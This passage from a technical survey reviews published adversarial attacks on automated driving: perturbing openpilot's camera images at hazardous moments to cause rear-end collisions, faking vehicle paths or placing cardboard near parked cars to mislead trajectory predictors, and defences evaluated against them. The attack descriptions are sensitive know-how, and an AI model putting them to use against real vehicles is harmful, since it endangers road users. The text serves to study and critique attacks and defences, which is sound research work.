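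The model estimates the distance and speed of the car ahead from the camera images. A Kalman filter combines these estimates with radar measurements, weighting each source by its expected noise. The filter assumes that errors average out to zero, so it smooths random noise but follows a steady error, much like the one-number memory in the worked example. A planner and a controller turn the result into throttle and brake commands.

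### Choosing the moment

Making the car ahead look further away achieves nothing if there is no car ahead or if it is pulling away. Zhou and colleagues used a safety engineering method that lists combinations of situation and control action in a table and marks those that could lead to an accident. For the action "accelerate", the table uses the headway time, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed, and the difference between the two cars' speeds.

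The only hazardous combination of the four is a headway time below a safe limit of 2 to 3 seconds and a closing gap. The attack starts only when this combination occurs. In one test scenario, the victim drives at 60 mph behind a car doing 35 mph, so the gap closes at 11 metres a second. With a limit of 2.5 seconds, the situation becomes hazardous when the cars are 67 metres apart. Checking the table takes about a millionth of a second and requires no training data.

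### Fitting the calculation into 50 milliseconds

The driving model processes a new image every 50 milliseconds, a fifth of the time that Joe and colleagues needed for one steering perturbation. Zhou and colleagues save time by not forecasting images. They also change only the pixels in a box around the car ahead that most affect the distance estimate.

The attack minimises

−∇g(d) + λ·‖Δ‖

Here g is a smooth curve fitted to the model's distance estimates d, and ∇g is its slope. Δ is the change to the pixels, and λ sets how strongly the attack favours small changes. Raising the slope makes the gap appear to shrink more slowly, or to grow. Zhou and colleagues chose to raise the slope rather than the distance itself because a sudden jump in the estimate would be easy to detect.

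The attack also saves computation by reusing the previous pattern. When a new image arrives, the attack moves the pattern to the car's new position, resizes it to match the car and continues optimising it. This works because little changes in the 50 milliseconds between images. In the scenario above, the gap shrinks by 0.56 metres, less than 1% of the distance, so the old pattern still nearly fits. At five rounds of calculation per image, the pattern goes through 100 rounds in a second, as many as Joe and colleagues' attack could run on a single image.

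Zhou and colleagues measured the computing time on comma.ai's device in a parked car. Finding the car ahead took 10.1 milliseconds per image. They give the total overhead as 1.52 milliseconds, which evidently excludes that step, but both figures are well within the limit. The limit has not changed much since. According to comma.ai's release notes, the model in *openpilot 0.9.9* also ran at 20 images a second.

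The calculation treats each distance estimate as a function of the current image and ignores the GRU, so it is a greedy attack with respect to the network's memory. If the pattern changes little from one image to the next, its effect may still build up in the hidden state. A simple test would be to remove the pattern during a drive and time how long the distance estimate stays wrong, but Zhou and colleagues did not do this.

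### Results in the simulator

The simulated car ran openpilot in a closed loop in CARLA. It approached a car that drove at a steady 35 or 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35 mph, or sped up from 35 to 50 mph. Zhou and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times and counted it as successful if the cars collided. For their standard gradient attack, they used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and limited it to five rounds per image.

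| Attack | No safety measures | Driver, with emergency braking off or using the altered images | Driver, with emergency braking on its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel values, chosen moment | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised pixel values, random moment | 3.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Standard gradient attack, chosen moment | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Full attack | 100% | 82.6% | 48.7% |

The full attack changed pixels by at most 1.5% of the brightness range, about 4 steps in 255. Random values applied at the same moments failed, which shows that the result depends on the optimisation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the full attack's advantage over the standard gradient attack to its reuse of earlier solutions. The standard attack failed completely once they added the safety measures, because its changes were visible enough to alert the simulated driver in every run.

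The comparison with random timing is not a fair test of timing, because the attacks also differed in duration. Attacks at random moments lasted only 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, while the full attack could continue for as long as the situation stayed hazardous. Even accelerating at openpilot's limit of 2 metres per second squared, a car closing at 11 metres a second needs more than four seconds to cover a gap of 67 metres. Most of the short attacks would therefore have ended too soon even if they had started at the right moment.

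### Emergency braking and the driver

The paper's main result with safety measures, an attack success rate of 82.6%, applies when emergency braking is either off or relies on the same altered images as the cruise control. Both cases occur in practice. For example, some cars lose their emergency braking when the owner installs openpilot. The success rate fell to 48.7% when emergency braking used an independent camera.

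Even 48.7% is surprisingly high given the paper's braking rules. The simulated system brakes at full force when the time to collision falls below v/9.8 seconds, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. At that moment the gap is r·v/9.8 metres, where r is the speed at which it is closing. Braking at 9.8 metres per second squared until the two cars' speeds match uses up r²/(2·9.8) metres, which is at most half the gap because r is no greater than v.

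The system also begins braking at 90% force much earlier, when the time to collision falls below v/2.8. With correct measurements, it should therefore have prevented every collision with a car travelling at a steady speed, as it did in all 500 of Zhou and colleagues' preliminary tests. They attribute the failures to the car's gradual approach, which delays braking. But a car approaching more slowly also needs less room to stop, so something else probably contributed, such as remaining errors in the combined distance estimate.

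The driver model has a similar weakness. The simulated driver notices an anomaly within 10 milliseconds and reacts 2.5 seconds later. Anomalies include warnings, unexpected acceleration and visible changes to the image on the screen, but a shrinking gap counts only when it is shorter than about one car length. If the gap is 4.5 metres and closing at 5 metres a second, the collision is 0.9 seconds away, so the driver will react too late. Someone watching the road would normally become concerned much sooner.

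In another experiment in the same paper, Zhou and colleagues replaced the live images with a recorded video and had the driver brake 2.5 seconds after the attack began in every run, which prevented all the collisions. An attentive driver might also prevent every collision under the subtler attack, while an inattentive one might do worse than the simulation of that attack suggests.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the average change on the screen needed to alert the driver, which is 15% by default. The attack's success rate stayed at 82.6% for all thresholds above 1.5%, but fell to 20.4% at 1% and to zero at 0.5%. In a study with 30 people in a parked car, nobody said they would take over after watching a video with the pattern at the strength used in the main tests. The study is good evidence that people don't see the pattern on the screen, but it did not test whether they would notice the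 car ahead getting closer.

### Why not change the commands directly?

The attacker in this study knows the driving software in detail and can read and rewrite live camera images inside the car. Someone with that much access may also be able to change the throttle and brake commands directly, which would require no image calculations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the driver or the safety systems would catch such a crude change earlier.

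Their own data can be used to test this reply. They ran an attack that replaced the commands with values chosen to stay within the safety limits. They also recorded the commands that the camera attack produced and fed them directly to the car.

| What the attacker changes | Emergency braking off | Emergency braking on |
|---|---|---|
| Images used by both cruise control and emergency braking | 82.6% | 82.6% |
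| Images used only by cruise control | does not apply | 48.7% |
| Commands, chosen to stay within limits | 81.9% | 20.3% |
| Commands, copied from the camera attack | not tested | 34.5% |

Without emergency braking, changing the images has practically no advantage over changing the commands, because the driver caught the two attacks about equally often. The data therefore contradict the reply in that setting.

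When the car has emergency braking, the camera attack succeeds far more often than the copied commands, mostly because its altered images also mislead the emergency braking. Gentler commands raised the success rate only from 20.3% to 34.5%, while the altered images raised it further to 82.6%. When the emergency braking had its own camera, the camera attack still succeeded more often than the copied commands (48.7% against 34.5%), possibly because it could respond to the situation while the copied commands were fixed.

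The reply is therefore correct for a car whose emergency braking depends on images that the attacker can change. But it leaves out the intermediate option of changing the distance estimate after the model has produced it. Zhou and colleagues show in an example that this changes the estimate more obviously than their own attack does, but they report no success rate. They also argue that anomaly detectors would notice cruder attacks, but the driver was the only such detector in their simulator.

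Some defenders assume the attacker has even deeper access. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained driving models against noise added both to the images and to the data passing between the model's internal modules. They report robustness 5 to 10 percentage points better than with other forms of adversarial training. An attacker with that much control may have easier targets than the model.

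### Recorded drives and a real car

On 200 one-minute videos of highway driving, the attack increased the estimated distance to the car ahead by 4.9 metres on average, compared with 0.15 metres for random pixel values. The error was much larger when the car ahead was close, which is when the driver most needs to avoid it. At less than 20 metres, the error was 18.7 metres, so the gap looked about twice as long as it was. Beyond 80 metres, it was only 3.7 metres. A nearby car fills more of the image, which gives the attacker more pixels to change.

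Zhou and colleagues then installed openpilot 0.8.9 in a 2020 Lexus NX. With both cars parked 10 to 50 metres apart, the average error was 16.2 metres. On the road, they ran two copies of the driving model. One received the original images and controlled the car, while the other received the altered images and only recorded its distance estimates, which were 15.3 metres too long on average. This test was open-loop, but it shows that the attack can keep up with a live camera on a moving car.

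For a closed-loop test, the researchers built a model car out of plastic pipe, attached a picture of a real car's rear, and moved the model with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 metres away with its cruise control set to 28 mph. Without the attack, it slowed and followed the model at about 5 mph. With the attack, it hit the model, although emergency braking was active. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact.

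This is stronger evidence than the Camry trials of Sato and colleagues, who played back a recorded model output, because here the attack ran on live images. But Zhou and colleagues do not report how many runs they made. Plastic pipe also reflects radar much less than a car does, so the radar may have contributed little to the distance estimate or the emergency braking. In the simulator, radar reduced the error but did not prevent the collisions.

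Simple image filters, such as compression, fewer brightness levels, added noise and smoothing, didn't help either. They either left the attack fully effective or made the car unsafe even without an attack. comma.ai has since replaced the model, and the release notes for *openpilot 0.10* list better detection of the car ahead. Better detection on ordinary roads does not necessarily make the model harder to attack, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment.

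### Two attacks on newer planners

Two attacks from 2026 target larger models that plan a path directly from camera images. Both take far too long to compute while the car is driving.

The planners in *Off the Rails* score a fixed set of candidate paths, between 20 and 16,384 of them, and choose one. The attacker only has to make an unsafe path score higher than the safe ones. With full knowledge of the planner and changes of up to 8 brightness steps in 255, the attack raised the collision rate from 1.0% to 38.4% for one planner and from 7.9% to 25.8% for the most resistant one. *Off the Rails* also reports a 100% success rate against all four planners, but it counts any drop in the driving score as a success. On one recorded drive, a random patch also reached 100% against one planner without causing any additional collisions.

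Computing a perturbation takes one to two seconds per image, or two to five minutes per recorded drive. At 20 metres a second, a car travels 20 to 40 metres while the attacker computes one perturbation. The scoring does not penalise this delay. The planner produces a path from recorded images, and a simulator moves the car along that path without generating new images. The result shows how badly one altered image can mislead one plan, but not how a series of such plans would affect a moving car.

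An attack that uses one fixed perturbation, computed in advance, is closer to what an attacker could do to a moving car. It produced a collision rate of 34.7% for the first planner, compared with 44.3% when perturbations were computed separately for each image. For the most resistant planner, the rates were 15.2% and 37.3%, compared with 11.1% without an attack. Computing the perturbation in advance therefore weakens the attack much more for some models than for others. Fixed perturbations also had almost no effect on planners of a different design from the one they were computed for, so the attacker needs the right model.

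In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker knows less. The attacker can compute gradients through the transformer that processes the images, but doesn't know the parts that turn the transformer's output into a path. The attack uses an image generator to make changes that are hard to see. The generator produces an image in a single step, but the attack repeats that step for 50 rounds of optimisation, which takes about 6.7 seconds per image.

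The paper's transfer tests give limited support for its suggestion that an attacker only needs to know that the victim contains a transformer. Images computed on the SimLingo model succeeded against the TransFuser model only 12.8% of the time. In the opposite direction the rate was 46.7%, slightly below the 50.7% for ordinary PGD. Success rates ranged from 69% to 88% in the main tests, where the attacker had the gradients of the victim's own transformer. Computing those gradients normally requires the transformer's parameters, so this "grey-box" attack still depends on knowing a large part of the model.

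Zeng and colleagues ran a closed-loop test, which *Off the Rails* did not. They altered one image in ten while SimLingo drove ten routes in CARLA. SimLingo completed every route without the attack, but only 17.3% of the route on average with it, with 1.5 collisions per route. The attack did more than stop the car, which often left the road. Low completion alone would not show this, because another attack reduced completion to zero by making the car stand still, without any collisions.

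Zeng and colleagues attribute the growing errors to disruption of the model's reasoning over time, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from errors carried forward through the car's position. It does show that a few altered images can derail a simulated drive, but the simulator must have paused during each calculation. On a real car with 30 images a second, ten images arrive in a third of a second, so the attack would have to run about 20 times faster.

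## Predicting the paths of other vehicles from their past movement

An automated car must anticipate where other vehicles will be in a few seconds. A trajectory predictor estimates this from their recent positions, and the planner uses the estimate to decide whether to brake, change lanes or carry on. An attacker can exploit the predictor by driving another car nearby along a slightly unusual path. The attacker needs no access to the victim's cameras or software, because the sensors measure the path correctly and the error arises in the prediction.

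In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe their attack as the first on trajectory prediction to account for real-world limits on driving.

### Three recurrent predictors

Zhang and colleagues attacked three predictors, all with recurrent layers:

- FQA uses an LSTM and sees only the vehicles' locations.
- GRIP++ passes locations and headings through convolutional layers and then a GRU.
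- Trajectron++ combines convolutional layers, an LSTM and a GRU. It also uses speeds and accelerations, and in one version a road map. It outputs several possible paths with probabilities, of which Zhang and colleagues used the most probable.

The experiments used 100 test scenarios from each of three datasets of recorded traffic. In Apolloscape, which covers city streets, a predictor receives six positions half a second apart and predicts the next six. In NGSIM (highways) and nuScenes (city streets), it receives two or three seconds of movement and predicts the next five or six seconds.

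The predictor runs a recurrent network over a sliding window of recent positions. At every time step, the network resets its hidden state and reads the whole window again, so an attacker cannot build up an error in the hidden state for longer than the two or three seconds the window covers.

### Limits on the attacker's path

The attacker starts with an ordinary drive and shifts the car's positions slightly. A real car must be able to follow the new path, and the path must still look like normal driving. Zhang and colleagues therefore required the car's speed, its acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate of change of each acceleration to stay within three standard deviations of their means in the recorded traffic.

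These limits differ between datasets. The largest permitted acceleration along the road is 1.5 metres per second squared in NGSIM and 2.6 in nuScenes, but 9.9 in Apolloscape, about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road.

No position may move by more than 1 metre. A lane in these recordings is about 3.7 metres wide and a car is about 1.7 metres wide, so a car in the middle of its lane has about 1 metre to spare on each side.

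If a path breaks any limit, the method multiplies all the shifts by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that keeps the path within the limits. One sharp jerk therefore shrinks the shifts at every other position. The check also covers three recorded positions on each side of the altered stretch, so that the car can join and leave it smoothly.

### Errors in a chosen direction

The usual measures of a predictor's accuracy are the average distance between predicted and actual positions, and the distance at the last predicted step. Neither includes the direction of the error, which matters to an attacker who wants to fake a lane change. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a directional error:

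D = (1/L) · Σ (p(i) − s(i)) · r(i)

Here p(i) is the predicted position at future step i, s(i) is the actual position, L is the number of predicted steps, and r(i) is an arrow of length 1 pointing left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the car's movement. The product with r(i) keeps only the part of the error in that direction.

Suppose a car drives straight ahead and covers 5 metres per step, while the predictor expects it to slow down and drift left.

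| Step | Actual position (forward, left) | Predicted position | Error to the left | Error to the rear | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (10, 0) | (9, 2) | 2.0 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | (15, 0) | (13, 3.5) | 3.5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Average | | | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The directional error is 2 metres to the left, which is −2 metres when measured to the right. By the last step, the car's predicted position is 3.5 metres too far left, almost a full lane. Zhang and colleagues consider an average error above 1.85 metres, half a lane width, likely to change the victim's decisions, because the predicted path then usually ends in another lane.

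An attack on a single frame uses PGD to find the shifts that maximise one of these errors in one prediction. An attack on several frames maximises the average error over consecutive predictions. This is harder because the same position is the newest in one window, the second newest in the next, and so on, and a shift that increases the error in one prediction may reduce it in another.

### How far the predictions moved

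On average across all models and recordings, the single-frame attack increased the average distance error by 167% and the final distance error by 150%. The directional error reached 2.03 metres sideways and 3.84 metres along the road, and 62.2% of attacks caused an error of more than half a lane width. That share apparently includes errors along the road, where half a lane width has no special meaning.

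The percentages also depend on how accurate a model was before the attack. On the highway recordings, the attack increased Trajectron++'s average error by 317%, from 2.31 to 9.64 metres, and GRIP++'s by 27%, from 7.29 to 9.24 metres, so the two models had about the same error under attack. FQA's error under attack was lower, at 7.05 metres. Zhang and colleagues explain that its LSTM relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to the earlier ones have little effect. In this case a short memory offers some protection, but FQA is much less accurate than Trajectron++ on ordinary driving.

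A planner repeatedly receives new predictions, so an attack over several frames is more relevant to real driving than an attack on one. On the Apolloscape recordings, the single-frame attack caused a sideways error of 2.49 metres, and 53.6% of attacks exceeded half a lane width. When the attack had to last three seconds, these figures fell to 0.95 metres and 22%. Reducing the permitted shift in the single-frame attack from 1 metre to 0.2 metres still left 27% of attacks exceeding half a lane width.

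Attackers without the predictor's parameters did about as well as those who had them. The black-box attack uses particle swarm optimisation, which keeps ten candidate paths and moves them towards the best ones found so far, for up to 100 rounds. This works because an Apolloscape path has only six positions, or twelve numbers, whereas a camera image has thousands of pixels. But the attacker must query the victim's predictor and read the predicted coordinates. A car on the road does not reveal these coordinates, so in practice the attacker needs a copy of the predictor.

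Adversarial paths computed against one model also increased the error of another in about 90% of cases, but sometimes only slightly. Paths computed against FQA or GRIP++ had about 16% of their original effect when used on Trajectron++. Paths computed against GRIP++ or Trajectron++ kept more than 60% of their effect when used on FQA.

### Guessing the surrounding traffic

The predictor uses the positions of all nearby vehicles, but an attacker who plans a path in advance doesn't know where the other vehicles will be. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker forecast their movements and compute the path from the forecast.

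They tested this in an appendix, on 75 Apolloscape scenarios with GRIP++ as the model under attack. The attacker observed all traffic for three seconds, used GRIP++ to forecast the other vehicles' positions for the next three, and computed an adversarial path for that period. The attack kept 95% of the effect it had with the other vehicles' true future positions. Most of the loss was in making the car appear to speed up, where the error fell from 4.80 to 3.92 metres. The other five measures hardly changed.

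The appendix does not report how wrong the forecasts were, but GRIP++'s ordinary error on these recordings is about 2 metres, so they can't have been very accurate. This did so little harm because the prediction for a car depends mainly on that car's own past movement. In another of the paper's tests, removing half or all of the other vehicles made no visible difference to the error under attack. Similarly, Joe and colleagues found that random inputs worked almost as well as a trained forecast.

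The attacker must also predict where the victim is going, because the false path has to cross the victim's planned path at the right time to cause a collision or a hard brake. This prediction is harder, and the appendix does not test it. The recorded vehicles also could not react to the attacker's unusual driving, as real drivers might.

The attacker must then follow the computed path precisely. Zhang and colleagues propose letting software drive the attacker's car, but they did not test this on a road.

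### From a wrong prediction to a hard brake

In one case study, the attacker drives beside the victim and shifts its own path by at most 0.5 metres for three seconds. The average leftward error in the attacker's predicted path grows from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, which looks like a lane change. Under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the victim would try to stop behind the point where the paths cross. This requires braking at 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The error is well below half a lane width, so a threshold of half a lane width misses some dangerous attacks.

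In another case, the attacker is actually changing lanes, and its altered path makes the victim detect the manoeuvre 2.5 seconds later. In a third, a car about 10 metres ahead varies its speed slightly, and the predictor forecasts that it will brake. The average rearward prediction error rises from 0.22 to 2.99 metres, and the victim slows down unnecessarily.

Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the fake lane change in a simulator with Baidu Apollo 6.0, and the Apollo car braked. Apollo's predictor is an LSTM that takes two seconds of movement as input, sampled ten times a second. The simulation is better evidence than the case studies because it includes a complete driving system, but the paper describes only one such scenario.

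### Smoothing the path

The adversarial paths change acceleration more often than normal ones. Zhang and colleagues based two defences on this difference. They added random shifts to half of the training paths and smoothed each path by replacing every position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Training with both defences reduced the error under attack by 28% according to the paper's introduction, or 26% according to its detailed results, but raised the error on normal driving by 11%.

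Like the Kalman filter in openpilot's cruise control, this averaging smooths out fluctuations but follows a steady shift. This fits the case studies, where smoothing helped against an attack that faked braking with a fluctuating speed but failed against one that hid a lane change with a smooth path.

Smoothing only suspicious paths harms normal predictions less than smoothing every path, but it depends on a good detector. The better of two detectors flagged 88% of adversarial paths and 27% of normal ones. Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so nearly every alarm there would be false.

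### Perturbing the controls instead of the positions

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, argued that limits taken from traffic statistics still allow paths that no car can drive. They note that accelerations in the nuScenes data exceed 20 metres per second squared, twice what a top sports car can achieve. This example doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' attack well, because they set their limit at three standard deviations, which was only 2.6. A stronger objection is that Zhang and colleagues did not limit curvature, which determines how far the front wheels must turn. In Cao and colleagues' tests, 9% to 14% of the paths from the earlier attack bent more sharply than a car can turn.

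*AdvDO* changes the driver's controls instead. At each step, the attacker chooses an acceleration a and a curvature κ, and a simple vehicle model computes the movement:

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)·Δt

φ(t+1) = φ(t) + v(t)·κ(t)·Δt

Here v is the speed, φ is the heading and Δt is the time step. Speed and heading determine the next position. Every operation is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the controls, through the positions. PGD uses this gradient to adjust the controls within the limits of a real vehicle.

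A vehicle's controls are hard to recover from positions recorded half a second apart, so Cao and colleagues first use the same vehicle model to fit a much finer path through those positions, and then attack that path. They assume the attacker knows the prediction model's parameters and the true future movement of every vehicle.

They tested Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, a predictor built from attention layers. The table gives the average distance error in metres on nuScenes for the versions that use a map.

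| Attack | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| Same method, with realistic limits | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| *AdvDO*, ending in the recorded state | 2.23 | 2.48 |
| *AdvDO*, starting from the recorded state | 3.39 | 3.20 |

The older method had almost no effect under realistic limits. *AdvDO* did far more damage within such limits, so an attack can do damage without impossible driving. The older method may be weak partly because it shrinks the whole perturbation when any part of it breaks a limit, which rules out many larger changes that the limits would allow.

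The attacks also affected planners. In 150 scenes, a rule-based planner collided 26 times and one using model predictive control collided 10 times when each followed a single six-second plan without updating it. Replanning every half second reduced the collisions to 12 and 7, respectively, even though the attacker was then misleading a series of predictions. The planner using model predictive control also left the road in 23 scenes. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react to avoid a collision, which may have inflated the counts.

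### When the recorded future becomes impossible

All these errors measure how far the prediction is from the path the car took next in the recording. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the altered car may no longer be able to follow that path. For example, a car in the recording might approach a junction and turn left. The attacker alters the approach so that the model predicts the car will go straight on. If the car is now going too fast to turn, it will go straight on and the prediction is correct, but the score still counts it as a large error.

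To fix this, they alter the future path along with the past one, keeping both drivable and close to the original. They tested the method on Trajectron++, which predicted 1.2 seconds ahead in 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator. The table shows the attacks that maximised average error under the same kind of limit on past positions.

| What the attacker changes | Average error (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
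|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Past positions | 4.05 | 53.4 |
| Past positions, method of Zhang and colleagues | 3.07 | 49.4 |
| Past controls | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| Past and future controls, future path kept close to the original | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Requiring the past movement to be possible removes about three quarters of the error, and also requiring the future movement to be consistent removes about three quarters of what remains. The final error is still twice the normal error, but it is only 25 centimetres.

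These figures can't be applied directly to the 2022 results. Moving one position by a distance d changes the acceleration measured there by 2d/Δt², where Δt is the time between positions. A shift of 10 centimetres therefore adds 20 metres per second squared in the simulator data, where positions are 0.1 seconds apart, but 0.8 in Apolloscape, where they are half a second apart. Schumann and colleagues also acknowledge that their data include collisions with extreme accelerations, which made the limits in the older method too loose. Cao and colleagues found that 9% to 14% of paths on nuScenes were impossible, which is probably a fairer estimate for the original setting.

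The criticism of the recorded future also applies only partly to the earlier work. Zhang and colleagues' check already covered three recorded positions after the altered stretch. In one version of *AdvDO*, the car is back at its recorded position, speed and heading when the prediction begins, so it can still follow the recorded future. That version increased the error by 22% for AgentFormer and 32% for Trajectron++, compared with 85% and 70% without this condition.

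Schumann and colleagues also introduced an attack in which the attacking car appears to be turning safely but then collides with the victim. About 72% of the paths computed from controls led to a collision that the predictor did not forecast. Before the prediction, these paths differed from normal driving by only 5 to 7 centimetres, and the prediction was about as accurate as usual for the original turn. The attacker mostly succeeds by changing course after the prediction. Past movement alone cannot rule out such a change, so the planner would have to leave enough room for it.

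### Training on attacked paths

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, adapted adversarial training to predictors. Their method, RobustTraj, addresses a difficulty that Dang-Nhu and colleagues also met in forecasting share prices. Many predictors draw random numbers to produce several possible futures, and these draws obscure the gradient. During the attack, RobustTraj replaces each draw with its most likely value. It then trains the predictor to minimise

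L(X + δ, Y) + L(X, Y) + 0.1·‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖

where X is the past movement, δ the attacker's change, Y the true future and f the part of the network that summarises the past. The middle term preserves accuracy on normal paths. The last term penalises the network if the attack changes its summary of the past, which in a recurrent predictor is essentially the hidden state. The training data also include extra paths that Cao and colleagues generated with a vehicle model.

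RobustTraj reduced AgentFormer's average error by 46%, from 5.09 to 2.73 metres, under attacks with shifts of up to 0.5 metres. AgentFormer's error on normal paths rose by less than 3%. In a test with a planner, collisions under attack fell from ten to zero.

The attack in the main comparison could move every position without limits on acceleration. Zhang and colleagues' attack, which shifts positions by up to 1 metre, respects such limits, so it is more relevant to a car on the road. Under this attack, RobustTraj reduced AgentFormer's error from 3.34 to 2.21 metres. The earlier combination of altered training paths and smoothing did not help, with an error of 3.44 metres.

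RobustTraj also reduced the error of Social-GAN, a predictor that uses LSTMs, from 20.15 to 6.94 metres under the unrestricted attack with 1-metre shifts.

### Cardboard around a parked car

Driving a precise path in traffic is difficult for an attacker, and a path computed for a victim travelling at one speed may fail if the victim travels at another. Lou, Zhu and colleagues found a way to make a parked car appear to move, which they presented at the 2024 USENIX Security conference in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*.

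The attacker places objects such as pieces of cardboard around the parked car. The victim's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, picks up the extra surfaces, and the detector draws a slightly inaccurate box around the car. As the victim approaches, the box shifts from one measurement to the next. The predictor receives a history of false movement and may predict that the parked car is about to pull out.

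The attack's effect still depends on the victim's speed. If the predictor uses two seconds of history, a victim travelling at 5 metres a second collected it over the last 10 metres, while one travelling at 10 metres a second collected it over the last 20. The cardboard looks different from those distances. In an early trial, Lou and colleagues found cardboard positions that made their test car brake suddenly, but the same positions had no dangerous effect when the car approached faster.

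The full method focuses on the prediction at one fixed point on the road and has two stages. It first uses PGD to find errors in the box that would make the predicted path cross the victim's planned path at a range of speeds. It then searches for object positions that produce these errors. The stages are separate because some of the processing between the sensor and the predictor is not differentiable.

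On nuScenes recordings, the attack achieved a collision rate of up to 63%. A "collision" here seems to mean that the victim's planned path crosses the path falsely predicted for the parked car, since the parked car never moves. Lou and colleagues also tested the attack on a real car with LiDAR. It worked at various speeds and despite small errors in placing the objects.

The attacker needs full knowledge of the victim's detector, tracker and predictor, as well as LiDAR recordings from earlier drives past the same spot, but receives no live data from the victim. As with the road patch on openpilot, the attacker does all the calculations beforehand and leaves the objects in place.

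### An attack that uses only yes-or-no answers

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker learn from the predictor only whether its prediction was wrong by more than a chosen amount. For example, an attack meant to fake a turn or lane change counted as successful only if it moved the predicted path at least 2 metres sideways on average.

The method starts with a random path that fools the predictor, often one far from normal driving. It then alternates between sideways steps, which keep roughly the same distance from the original path, and steps towards that path. It keeps a step only if the new path still fools the predictor. In one example, the difference from the original fell from 9.48 metres to 1.20 metres after 24 queries and 0.29 metres after 2,007. The main tests allowed 1,000 queries per scenario.

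The attack succeeded in 76% to 81% of scenarios against GRIP++ and Trajectron++ without a map, but in only 41% against Trajectron++ with a map. Zhang and colleagues had also found that a map reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack by 31%. A map gives the network information that the attacker's car cannot alter by swerving.

Li and colleagues did not limit acceleration or curvature during the search, but counted an attack as successful only if the final path met the limits of a vehicle model. They consider the method practical because it needs neither gradients nor the model's internals. But someone has to compute the yes-or-no result the method uses from the predicted coordinates and the car's true later path. As with Zhang and colleagues' black-box attack, this requires a copy of the predictor, and an attacker who has one could usually read the coordinates directly.

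### Recurrent and attention-based victims

Several later studies still attack recurrent networks. Li and colleagues used GRIP++ and Trajectron++, and the 2025 critique used only Trajectron++. Lou and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, which uses attention.

Cao and colleagues suggest in *AdvDO* that attention may make AgentFormer more vulnerable, because it lets any past state directly affect any future one. Their results support this for the average error but not for the error in the final position, which rose by 51% for AgentFormer and 109% for Trajectron++.

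Newer tests are just as mixed. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) attacked Trajectron++ and ADAPT, another predictor that uses attention, by shifting vehicles' paths by up to 0.25 metres while keeping them drivable. On recordings from German roundabouts, Trajectron++'s average error rose from 0.12 to 4.99 metres, while ADAPT's rose from 0.54 to 0.66. On the simulated left turns, ADAPT's error rose by 60% and Trajectron++'s by 40%. The training data and the type of manoeuvre seem to matter at least as much as whether the network is recurrent.

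The defence in that study runs the predictor on 20 copies of the past path, each with different random noise, and averages the predictions. For Trajectron++ on the roundabouts, the most effective version added noise to the controls during both training and use. It reduced the error under attack from 4.99 to 0.49 metres but raised the error without an attack from 0.12 to 0.38 metres. For ADAPT, noise added only during use slightly improved the predictions both with and without an attack. For Trajectron++ on the left turns, when the attacker could shift the path by a metre, even the best version reduced the error only from 2.06 to 2.02 metres.

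## Simulated robots controlled by policies with memory

In reinforcement learning, a network learns to make decisions itself, whereas a trajectory predictor only informs the planner that makes them. The agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Every test of such a policy is closed-loop. A failed run uses only computing time, so researchers can train hundreds of attackers against one victim policy. They can also train the same robot with and without memory and compare the two under attack.

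### False observations of an unchanged world

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) added an attacker to this model and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the attacker replaces the true state s with a false observation ŝ from a permitted set B(s), usually all states within ε of s. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. For example, an error in a GPS reading does not move a car, but it can make the car steer into a wall.

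For a fixed policy π without memory, the total reward V(s) under the worst possible attack satisfies

V(s) = min Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · Σ p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

where the minimum runs over all ŝ in B(s) and the second sum over all next states s′. Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the agent takes action a after observing ŝ, p is the probability of the next state, and R is the reward. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because V(s′) appears on the right, this attacker counts later harm as well as immediate harm, unlike the greedy attacker of Joe and colleagues.

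The attack also changes which policies are good. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state world in which the policy that is best without an attacker gets no reward when an attacker misreports the states, because it takes the wrong action every time. An agent that acts at random still gets some reward, since false reports don't affect it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that under attack, sometimes no memoryless policy is best from every state, because increasing the reward from one state means reducing it from another.

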